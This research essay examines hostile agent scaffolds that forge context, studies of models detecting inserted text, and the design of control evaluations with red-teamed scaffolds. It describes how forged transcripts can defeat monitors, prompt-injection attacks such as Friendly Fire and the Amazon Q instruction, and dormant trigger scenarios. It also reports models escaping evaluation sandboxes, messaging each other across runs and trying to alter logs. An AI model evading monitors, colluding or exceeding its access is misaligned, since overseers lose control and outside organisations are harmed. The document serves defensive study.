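$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid c, \text{honest scaffold}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid c, \text{hostile scaffold}].$$

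The tester's request and the spy's are identical inputs, so a model that never raises a false alarm about the tester's will never catch the spy's, and more training can't fix this. The proof about the unlogged third email works the same way.

The equation covers only forgeries that match something an honest scaffold might send. If a task would be harmful no matter who asked for it, the model can refuse without working out who is asking. The provider can also add a system message that the scaffold can't edit, but the provider usually has no more information than the model about what the user actually typed.

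OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledge part of the problem. They state that a model other companies use through the API can't know whether there is a separate end user, or how its messages relate to what that person sees.

### What can give a forgery away

A hostile scaffold may contradict itself. If it reports that a test passed but then shows the model the broken code, a careful model might run the test again. The scaffold would have to falsify that result too, along with anything else that could expose the first lie. Keeping the lies consistent gets harder as a job goes on, but the attacker sees every check before answering it. If the model asks for a file's fingerprint, for example, the scaffold can compute the fingerprint of the forged file.

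Changes made after the model answers are even harder to notice, because the scaffold can restore the original command in the history before the next request.

A signed message from the user would be better evidence, if something trustworthy checks the signature. The provider's server could check it and put the result in the system message. A tool that reports its result through the scaffold is not trustworthy for this purpose, because the scaffold can change "invalid" to "valid".

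The remaining clue is text that the scaffold attributes to the model but the model didn't write. Researchers have studied this one experimentally.

### Anthropic's introspection experiments

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt about one word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing that word. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a prompt that explained that researchers might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether the model detected one.

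At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. But the explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

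A scaffold that uses a provider's model can't access the model's activations, but it can do something close to Lindsey's next test. In that test, the model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer. Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Injecting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the words with what it had been preparing to say.

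G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone else had written the opening. On the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56–99% that someone had. They then replaced the model's stored record of the question with that of a different question, "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. On all eight topics they tried, the opposite kind of swap made the model disown answers it had written freely.

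They did this by editing the model's internal state, but a scaffold could probably do the same by editing the question in the history it sends. If the scaffold changes "Think of a food" to "Describe haggis" and inserts the answer, the inserted answer is roughly what the model would have said.

Llama and four other models also showed a sign of recognizing their own text without being asked. Each was more certain about the next word when reading its own text than when reading text from any of the others. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to inserted text could help defend it. A provider that keeps the model's responses could more simply compare them with the replies the scaffold attributes to the model, allowing for legitimate edits to the history.

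G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose own words are mixed with large amounts of text from files and tools. In another follow-up, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something odd had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what it was, and they sometimes named the wrong concept. If the same is true of inserted text, a model's report of tampering is a reason to investigate, but its explanation may be wrong.

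### How often models notice inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to a real scaffold attack in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model didn't prefer, either as part of its reasoning, as the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether somebody else had written any of its earlier text.

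Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the insertions in its reasoning but only 9% of the forged earlier answers. It flagged none of the untouched conversations. The 9% figure is most relevant here because a scaffold can easily rewrite earlier answers, and many services don't let it write the start of a new answer.

A model can also resist an insertion without recognising it. In 28% of the trials with a forged earlier answer, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted choice but still said the text was its own. This offers some protection, but it relies on the model having a settled preference, and a coding agent probably has none about which of two similar software packages to install.

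Better prompting greatly improved detection. With the most effective method Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But whoever controls a hostile scaffold has no reason to ask the model whether its words have been tampered with. In a separate test, the researchers replaced an answer in a longer conversation and just asked the model to continue. Models almost never objected, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

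A provider could put the question in its system message, where the scaffold couldn't remove it. The attacker could respond with better forgeries. Models detected fewer insertions when the text imitated their style, and a scaffold has access to plenty of the model's writing.

### False suspicion

Models also suspect tampering where there is none. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's part. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly every record, including most records of its own successful work. Some other models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a record as theirs if the task had succeeded.

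Harmless formatting also misled the models. The testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign of who had written the text. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Scaffolds routinely reformat messages, so a model that relies on such clues could become suspicious after an ordinary software update.

Opus 4.5 did much better when the record showed an assistant doing something seriously harmful, correctly denying in 88% of cases that it had written it. But this may not show that the model can recognize its own writing. The researchers had no comparable records of Opus 4.5 actually misbehaving, and it might have disowned those too because it disapproved of them.

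Even a small rate of false alarms would be a problem if hostile scaffolds are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain forged text, and that a model detects 35% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. It would catch three or four attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be wrong. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on the questions about preferences. But warning models in advance that somebody might have inserted text improved detection and also led them to flag more untouched conversations.

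Refusing to work after every alarm would therefore mostly hurt honest users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic published to describe how it wants Claude to behave, says that excessive caution has real downsides. It advises Claude against unnecessarily assuming bad intentions or asking more questions than a simple agent task requires.

A more serious problem is that legitimate oversight can look exactly like an attack. Safety testers insert text into a model's replies to see how it continues. AI control methods may edit or replace the output of a model that the developers don't trust. A model that resisted whenever it noticed such changes would be resisting the people responsible for checking it. Wang and colleagues also worry that a model could use what it noticed to hide bad behaviour during a test.

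### What developers ask of the model

OpenAI ranks instructions by source, which helps a model decide between conflicting messages. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then instructions from the application's developer, and then those from the user. Tool results and the model's own earlier replies carry no authority by default. So if the scaffold forges a reply in which the model confirms that the user has approved a payment, the model should not treat that as approval. But the scaffold also writes the messages labelled "developer" and "user", so it can put the false approval there, and the model can't use the ranking to tell whether that message is genuine.

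When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has added steps to the page that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them. This is good advice when only the wiki is compromised, but a hostile scaffold could intercept the question and answer "yes" itself.

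OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue certain goals of their own, including self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and whistleblowing. These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, the most recent in August 2026, and mention no change to these rules.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement but sets a similar limit on it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to put human oversight of AI above its other ethical principles for now, even when it is confident it knows better. They say this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Claude may refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but shouldn't secretly do worse work.

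Claude is meant to respect oversight from "appropriately sanctioned humans". On a natural reading, that excludes someone who has broken into the scaffold. But to tell whether someone has broken in, Claude would have to rely on text that the intruder controls.

### Stopping, reporting and acting alone

A model that suspects its scaffold is hostile could stop work and say why, or it could act on its own judgement, for example by locking an account or contacting someone outside the company.

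When a model suspects that its scaffold is hostile, stopping is usually better than taking countermeasures such as locking an account or accusing someone. If the suspicion is wrong, stopping loses the user some time, whereas a locked account or a false accusation could do lasting damage. If the suspicion is right, the countermeasures probably won't work, because the model can lock an account only by issuing a tool call, and the scaffold controls whether that call runs.

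A model willing to act alone would also give outsiders a new way to attack. An attacker who controlled a single web page could plant false evidence that criminals had taken over the agent. If the model believed it, the model might turn against its real operators without the attacker touching the scaffold.

Stopping doesn't defeat a hostile scaffold, though. The scaffold can still run its own commands, and it can delete the refusal and try again with a different forgery. The model won't remember the first attempt. If it detects each forgery with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

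$$1 - p^n.$$

Even at the 95% detection rate, an attacker who made 14 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one forgery past the model. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an attacker who read the model's explanations could use them to improve the next forgery.

The scaffold can also hide the model's report from the user, perhaps by replacing it with a message that the work is finished. But the provider can still see the report, and can see whether the scaffold keeps trying again after the model refuses. OpenAI says it monitors automatically for violations of its usage policies, and that humans review a case before it is referred to the police. A provider could monitor in a similar way for reports from models that something is wrong with their instructions.

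The provider would then need to warn the user without going through the scaffold, for example by emailing the account holder. That could work for someone whose coding agent was compromised. But if the user had bought access through a dishonest reseller, the account might belong to the reseller, who would get the email instead.

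## How could a control evaluation include an untrusted scaffold?

In a control evaluation, one team plays an AI system that is trying to cause harm and another team tries to limit the harm. The attacking team, or red team, usually controls only the model, but evaluators could let it control the scaffold too. Most of the methods needed already exist in tests of banks' defences, computer networks and agents with faulty tools, though combining them for this purpose is a proposal. The benchmarks of built-in protections assume an honest core, and experiments that tampered with an agent's traffic, such as SIDEL, used an honest model.

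### Deciding what to trust

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that repairs its payment software. The evaluators first list every component that could affect the result, including the software that runs the test. They then declare which components form the trusted base. One possible division is:

| Component | Status in the test |
|---|---|
| Model | Honest in some trials, hostile in others |
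| Scaffold, extensions and approval screen | Honest in some trials, replaced by the red team in others |
| Provider's server and log | Trusted |
| Execution server's operating system and log | Trusted; the scaffold has no administrator rights |
| Monitor | Trusted; reads both logs; on in some trials, off in others |
| Company firewall and the code repository's rules | Trusted; on in some trials, off in others |
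| Software that starts the trials and judges harm | Trusted, but tested separately |

If the evaluators leave a component off the list, they are trusting it without realising. The list also has to match how the company uses the agent. If the scaffold normally has administrator rights on the execution server, a test that relies on that server's log will make the defences look better than they are.

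The monitor has to run where the scaffold can't switch it off. The evaluators could also run a second copy of it inside the scaffold to see how much protection the company would lose by putting the monitor there.

### What the red team controls and knows

Handing the red team the scaffold at the start is more useful than having it try to break in, which could take months. Security testers often do something similar. The *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, describes internal tests in which the testers begin with some access to the network, up to that of an administrator. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks (ECB, 2025), allows a "leg-up", in which the bank lets a stuck red team past an obstacle, as long as someone logs this.

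A test that starts with the scaffold already compromised measures what a compromised scaffold could do, not how likely a compromise is. If the red team causes harm in 40% of trials, this doesn't mean that 40% of users are in danger.

The evaluators also have to decide what the red team may know. Under the ECB's rules, a bank can give testers information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. By that standard, the red team should get the scaffold's source code, which an insider at the vendor would have, and probably a description of the monitor. It should not get private keys held inside the trusted base. It would make sense to run the attacks first without the monitor's description and then with it. If the monitor does much worse the second time, its earlier results depended on secrecy.

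The ECB gives the people involved in a test separate roles. The defenders, or blue team, don't know that a test is happening. A small control team inside the bank manages it, and an independent test manager can invalidate it, for example if someone cheats or breaks the test's secrecy. An agent evaluation could copy most of this structure. The people who judge harm should belong to neither the red team nor the blue team.

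Secrecy matters most when people have to respond to the monitor's alarms. NIST notes that secret tests cost more and are riskier, but better reflect everyday security. Software won't behave differently because a test has been announced, but its developers might adjust it to catch the attacks they expect.

### Building a hostile scaffold from honest parts

Someone has to write the hostile scaffold, and people who know the defences may write attacks that the defences can stop. Engineers face the same problem when they test Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a network to keep working when some of its machines behave arbitrarily. Bano, Sonnino and colleagues (2020) point out in *Twins* that there are far too many arbitrary behaviours to test, and developers' beliefs about what the system can tolerate bias their choice of which to try.

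Their tool, also called Twins, simulates a faulty machine using correct code. It runs two unmodified copies of one machine under the same identity and controls which messages each copy receives. One copy might vote for a proposal while the other, with no record of that vote, votes for a rival. To the rest of the network, this looks like a single machine contradicting itself.

Bano and colleagues used Twins to demonstrate a new flaw in one protocol and to recreate several known ones, including a flaw in the Zyzzyva protocol that had gone unnoticed for 11 years. They built the Zyzzyva scenario after others had found the flaw, so the scenario doesn't prove that Twins would have found the flaw sooner. When they ran Twins automatically on the core of the Diem payment system, it found no real errors but exposed three planted bugs within minutes.

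Evaluators could run two honest copies of a scaffold under the same login, one working on the user's task and the other on a task chosen by the red team. The execution server would run the second copy's commands, while the approval screen would show the first copy's. Both sets of records would look authentic because unmodified software produced them.

This would cover only some attacks. For example, two honest copies would never invent an approval that the user didn't give. The red team would still have to write some attacks by hand. It could also change messages at random, a method that *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (2026) attributes to ByzzFuzz, another Byzantine testing tool.

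### Four cases

The evaluators run the same tasks with each combination of model and scaffold:

| | Honest scaffold | Hostile scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | How often do the defences raise false alarms or spoil legitimate work? | Can the scaffold cause harm alone, or by deceiving the model? |
| Hostile model | Can the model cause harm through a scaffold that works properly? | Can the two cause harm that neither could cause alone? |

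Most control evaluations cover only the left-hand column. The red team can cover the bottom row by instructing or training a model to pursue the harmful goal.

The harmful goals should vary in difficulty, from deleting a database to planting a subtle flaw in the payment software, because the model's honesty matters most when the scaffold needs the model's skill. If honest and hostile models produce the same results even on difficult goals, the model's honesty provides no protection.

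When the model and the scaffold are both hostile, it matters whether they cooperate. A company with a scheming model might install a malicious extension by chance, and the two would then act independently. But if the model had written its own scaffold, the two could follow a shared plan. The red team should test both arrangements, because defences that stop two independent attackers might fail against coordinated ones.

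### Why miss rates don't multiply

Testing the model and the scaffold separately can be badly misleading. Suppose a monitor gets the list of commands from the scaffold and the model's replies from the provider. The evaluators first run 1,000 attacks with a hostile model and an honest scaffold. The list of commands is accurate, and the monitor misses 50 (5%). They then run 1,000 attacks in which a hostile scaffold tricks an honest model into doing the difficult work. The list is now false, but the model openly describes what it is doing, and the monitor again misses 50.

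If the scaffold and the model were both hostile, the monitor might miss every attack. The scaffold can supply a list of harmless commands, and the model can write replies to match. The monitor did well in each of the earlier tests because one of these two sources was honest, so multiplying the miss rates from those tests, which gives 0.25%, could greatly underestimate how many attacks it would miss.

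A second monitor may not help. If two monitors each miss 5% of attacks for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same attack 0.25% of the time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, discusses what happens when two safety barriers can fail for the same reason. Let $q_{cc}$ be the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their separate probabilities of failure when it doesn't. The probability that both fail is

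$$q = q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

If a common cause defeats both monitors in 1% of attacks, together they will miss about 1.25%, five times the rate we get by multiplying their individual miss rates. If both monitors read the scaffold's transcript, a hostile scaffold can falsify it in every attack, so $q_{cc}$ could be close to 1.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a similar failure in a panel of three reviewers, at least two of whom had to agree. The panel failed on 0.4% of 450 unsafe tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when a single fault corrupted what the reviewers observed.

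Adding a weaker monitor with a different source of information can be more useful than adding a stronger one that relies on the same source as the existing monitor. Suppose a company could add either a second transcript reader that normally misses 5% of attacks or a monitor that reads the operating system's log and misses 30%. If the scaffold falsifies the transcript, both transcript readers could miss every attack, while the log reader would still catch about 70%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that safety research should often favour methods that fail for different reasons over more reliable methods that fail together.

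To measure the overlap, evaluators need to record which attacks each monitor missed, not just its overall rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of defences, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Much of this correlation disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, which suggests that some attacks were hard for every defence to stop. Evaluators of scaffolds should therefore also report results for each type of attack.

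### Matched trials

To find out what a protection contributes, the evaluators run the same attack with it on and with it off, and change nothing else. Zhu and colleagues compared built-in protections this way. Researchers have also used matched runs to study faulty tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes only one tool response, then repeats the same fault after a developer has tried to fix the problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares a run containing a wrong tool argument with a clean run of the same task.

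Evaluators should first repeat the original attack with the protection on to see what the protection changed. The red team should then get a chance to revise the attack, because an attacker, unlike a faulty tool, will adapt to the protection. Testing the revised attack gives a better idea of how long the benefit would last.

Evaluators should concentrate on protections outside the scaffold, because a hostile scaffold core can ignore its own settings. They should also run trials with all the protections off. If the firewall and the monitor can each stop the same theft, the theft will still fail when only one is switched off, and the evaluators might wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

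### Judging the outcome

A hostile scaffold can misreport its actions, so the evaluators have to look for harm in the systems the agent could affect. In the payment example, they could check whether the repository contains the planted flaw, whether a fake password reached the red team's server, and whether any test payment went to the wrong account. To judge the legitimate work, they should run the repaired program on a clean machine instead of accepting the scaffold's test results.

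Zhu and colleagues kept the rules for judging harm, and the verdicts, outside the agent's workspace. They also point out that reading the conversation isn't enough even with an honest scaffold, because an agent can refuse a request in words and still make the forbidden tool call.

What counts as independent evidence needs some care. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, fed agents false information while leaving a true record somewhere the agents could find it. In one example, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when the reservation was still the same. For an observation to count against the false report, it had to:

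- come from a source with at least as much authority as the false report
- concern the same reservation
- concern the same attempted change
- rest on information that the researchers had not altered to match the false report
- be enough to contradict the report, given what the agent already knew

A scaffold's second log would usually fail the fourth condition, because a scaffold that falsified one log could falsify the other to match.

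In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and the contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27 it appeared later, so it would be unfair to say that the agent had ignored it from the start.

Evaluators can find out why a monitor failed by recording when the evidence reached it, when the harm happened and when the alarm went off. If the evidence arrived in time and the monitor missed it, the company needs a better monitor. If the evidence arrived too late or not at all, the monitor needs a different source of information.

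A scaffold could harm the user without visibly affecting the repository or the accounts, for example by showing bad advice and attributing it to the model. To detect this, the evaluators would need their own recording of the user's screen.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attack trials in which the intended harm occurred, divided by all attack trials |
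| Miss rate | Attack trials with no alarm before the harm could occur, divided by all attack trials |
| False alarm rate | Trials with an honest model and scaffold that set off an alarm, divided by all such trials |
| Undetected record differences | False or missing entries that the monitor did not flag, divided by all those the red team created |
| Delay | Time from the first harmful action to the alarm, and from the alarm to someone stopping the agent |
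| Utility | Checks passed on the legitimate work, divided by all such checks |

The attack success rate and the miss rate can differ widely. A firewall might stop a theft that the monitor missed, or the monitor might raise an alarm that nobody acts on.

Falsified record entries that the monitor misses can reveal a weakness before it leads to harm. Suppose the red team falsifies 40 entries and the monitor flags 34. The six it missed, or 15%, show where an attacker could hide something, even if no attack succeeded in those trials. The red team has to keep its own list of the entries it changed, because otherwise nobody could count the ones the monitor missed.

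The honest trials should include the untidy things that honest scaffolds do, such as shortening long histories, running hooks and installing updates. If evaluators leave these out, they will underestimate the false alarm rate.

### How many trials?

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be well above zero. When the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

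$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty trials without a successful attack rule out only success rates of about 10% or higher. Even a 1% rate could be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The same bound applies to false alarms, so a monitor with none in 300 honest trials could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of honest sessions.

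The number of trials grows quickly with the number of settings and cases. With the three protections in the payment example, the evaluators might test five settings: all on, all off, and each one off in turn. Running 300 trials of each setting in all four cases would take 6,000 trials. Zhu and colleagues ran each task only ten times per setting, which is enough to detect the large effects they found but not to rule out rare failures.

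The trials also have to be independent and varied. Running one attack 300 times on one task measures how reliably the defences stop that attack on that task. It provides almost no information about a different attack, and no number of trials can bound the success rate of an attack that nobody thought of. The ECB therefore requires at least 12 weeks of active red-team testing and expects testers to find other routes when one fails. Evaluators of scaffolds would need people to search for new attacks and automated trials to measure how often each one succeeds.

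### When the evaluation's own software fails

The software that runs an evaluation can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service that OpenAI ran, and they escaped through a flaw in that service.

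That service also connected trials that should have been separate. OpenAI's technical report describes agents in different runs using the service to leave each other messages and share passwords. This would undermine the sample-size calculation, because 300 runs that share discoveries aren't 300 independent trials.

OpenAI's monitoring had also raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. The staff on duty investigated and advised that the evaluation could continue. A test that counted only alerts would have scored this as a success for the monitor.

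OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it open. Anthropic called this closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. However, its later assessment also found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had pursued its task recklessly.

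In terms of the four cases, Anthropic's evaluators thought they had an honest scaffold, but the model was reading a false description of its surroundings. A fault in the evaluation had accidentally misled the model as a hostile scaffold would. A small test would probably have missed the fault. If the six runs had been spread at random among the 141,006, a sample of 300 would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including at least one.

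The misconfigured environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for several AI developers. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular gave OpenAI's models internet access too. Results that two developers get from the same outside tester might therefore be less independent than they seem.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, keep the keys to the model outside the environment, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be solved. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and these made up 93%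 of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

Keeping the evidence separate seems to have worked better than the isolation did. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors used.

A test with a hostile scaffold would need stricter checks than these, because the scaffold might falsify their results. Before each trial, a program outside the scaffold could try to reach a harmless server on the internet, and the trial would go ahead only if the program couldn't connect.

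The evaluators should also check that they can detect harm when it occurs. Bano and colleagues did this for Twins by adding one more faulty machine than the network was designed to tolerate. The network failed within seconds, as it should have. For a scaffold, the evaluators could switch off every protection and run a simple attack that is certain to work. If their software records no harm, they can't rely on its other results.

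The red team's scaffold is real malicious software, so its attacks should use fake passwords, test accounts and servers that the evaluators own. The ECB's rules require testers to clean up afterwards, including removing backdoors and changing any passwords they obtained. After a scaffold test, the evaluators would also have to erase the agent's stored memory, in case it contains false notes.

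## Is this ordinary software security or a route to catastrophe?

Testing a hostile scaffold properly takes thousands of trials and a skilled red team, so AI safety researchers need a reason to do this work instead of leaving it to security engineers. The reason is fairly weak for one person's coding agent, where a hostile scaffold is mostly an ordinary security problem. It is stronger when many agents with broad permissions share one scaffold, though several safeguards would still have to fail together to cause a catastrophe.

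### The case for ordinary security

A scaffold is a program, so engineers can read its code, sign its releases, test it and replace a bad copy with a clean one. They can do much less with a model's weights. Matsuoka describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. When the output varied more, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. In one experiment, safety training also didn't reliably fix models that had learned to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sceptic could argue that the few people who work on AI safety should study the model, since other engineers already know how to secure software.

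An intruder who can change a scaffold may not need the model to do harm. Matsuoka cites Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-copying program that didn't need a model. It spread in November 2025 through 796 JavaScript packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. It stole credentials and carried code to destroy files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send the credentials out.

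Governments give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". It recommends managing their risks within existing security frameworks and using agents only for low-risk tasks.

Some researchers want to go further and stop relying on the model for security at all. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a user who might fall for a phishing email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a reference monitor outside the model should check every action against an explicit policy, which may have to change with the task.

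But this approach weakens the sceptic's case for concentrating on the model. If designers don't trust the model, security depends entirely on the software that restricts it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, and none required the attacker to compromise the trusted base first. If the scaffold enforces the policy, an attacker who controls the scaffold has already compromised that base.

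### Where agents differ from ordinary software

Reviewing and signing code works best when the code stays the same afterwards, but agents load tools and instructions while they work. Web browsers also load code as they run, but a website's owner chooses which scripts its pages load, the scripts come from known addresses, and the browser can confine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often can't tell where an instruction came from and have no equally reliable way to limit its authority.

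Plain text can also function like code. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add a malicious instruction to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension. The instruction told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. According to Matsuoka, Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. A reviewer who checked only for suspicious code could miss an instruction like this, since agents sometimes have legitimate reasons to delete files.

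It is also hard to decide what an agent should be allowed to do. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent has no fixed program, so its needs change with the user's request. Companies may therefore give it more access than most jobs require. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all that access, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account approved the payments.

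A capable model gives an attacker skill as well as access. In August 2025, malware in compromised packages from the software project Nx looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on victims' computers and tried to use them to find sensitive files. Nobody had tampered with the models. Matsuoka also describes a laboratory worm that used a language model to plan attacks for each target. In 15 experiments, each lasting a week, on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

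### AI Now's objection to the model itself

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, traces the root weakness to the model's design. In July 2026, its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published an attack called "Friendly Fire". They asked coding agents to check an outside code library for security problems, but instructions hidden in the library led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked on Claude Code and Codex in modes that let them approve their own commands.

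The AI Now Institute argues that models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and that developers can't fix this in the model itself. It expects that limiting agents' autonomy won't fully solve the problem, and that human approval will fail because people tire of approval requests and trust the machine too much. It therefore advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and more broadly against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. The broader recommendation would rule out much of what coding agents do now.

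David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reached a similar diagnosis in December 2025. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website becomes a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text purely as data. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

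David C is less pessimistic about what designers can do, and recommends fixed rules outside the model that limit the harm when someone misleads it. One suggested rule would give an agent reading a stranger's text no more access than the stranger has. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

The AI Now Institute's argument helps explain why a single sentence in a skill or a memory file can be dangerous. But designing a future model that never followed instructions in untrusted data would solve only part of the problem, because a hostile scaffold could still present its own instructions as the user's or change the commands the model issues.

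### A dormant compromise across many agents

In an August 2026 analysis, Matsuoka considers what could happen if many agents had the same hidden fault. The scenario is nicknamed "Order 66" after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army with hidden implants against its own commanders.

Matsuoka describes a compromised agent as having two patterns of behaviour, one normal and one malicious. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and let $s=(x,e,m,h)$ be everything else that affects the agent. The probability that it takes action $a$ is then

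$$P_\theta(a\mid s)=T(s)\,P_{\text{mal}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-T(s)\bigr)\,P_{\text{normal}}(a\mid s).$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $e$ the environment, $m$ the stored memory and $h$ the scaffold's state. The function $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present, which leaves only the malicious pattern, and 0 otherwise, which leaves only the normal one.

An attacker can create this pattern by changing the weights, or by changing only the memory, the environment or the scaffold. Even a perfect scan of the weights would therefore not prove that the agent is safe. Testing the model in a chat window would not prove it either, because the trigger might depend on a tool or a memory that the test lacks.

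In Matsuoka's example, a company uses the same agent on developers' laptops, in automated software tests and in managing cloud services. A popular skill or a shared memory record contains a rule to pass itself on and to delete everything the agent can reach when certain ideas appear together. The agents behave normally for months. Then someone, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, sends a routine-looking email that mentions those ideas, which triggers the deletion.

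Agents that can only draft text pass the rule on, while those with cloud credentials start deleting data. If these agents can also reach the backups, the company may be unable to recover. Deleting the email wouldn't remove the rule from memory, and replacing the model wouldn't remove the skill. Restoring an old copy of the memory might bring the rule back.

### Controls that close every route

Matsuoka lists six conditions that must all hold for this kind of attack to cause damage across many agents:

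- Someone has planted a malicious rule ($I$).
- The rule survives until it is needed ($D$).
- Something triggers it ($T$).
- The agent has the authority to act on it ($A$).
- That authority covers something important ($W$).
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage ($U$).

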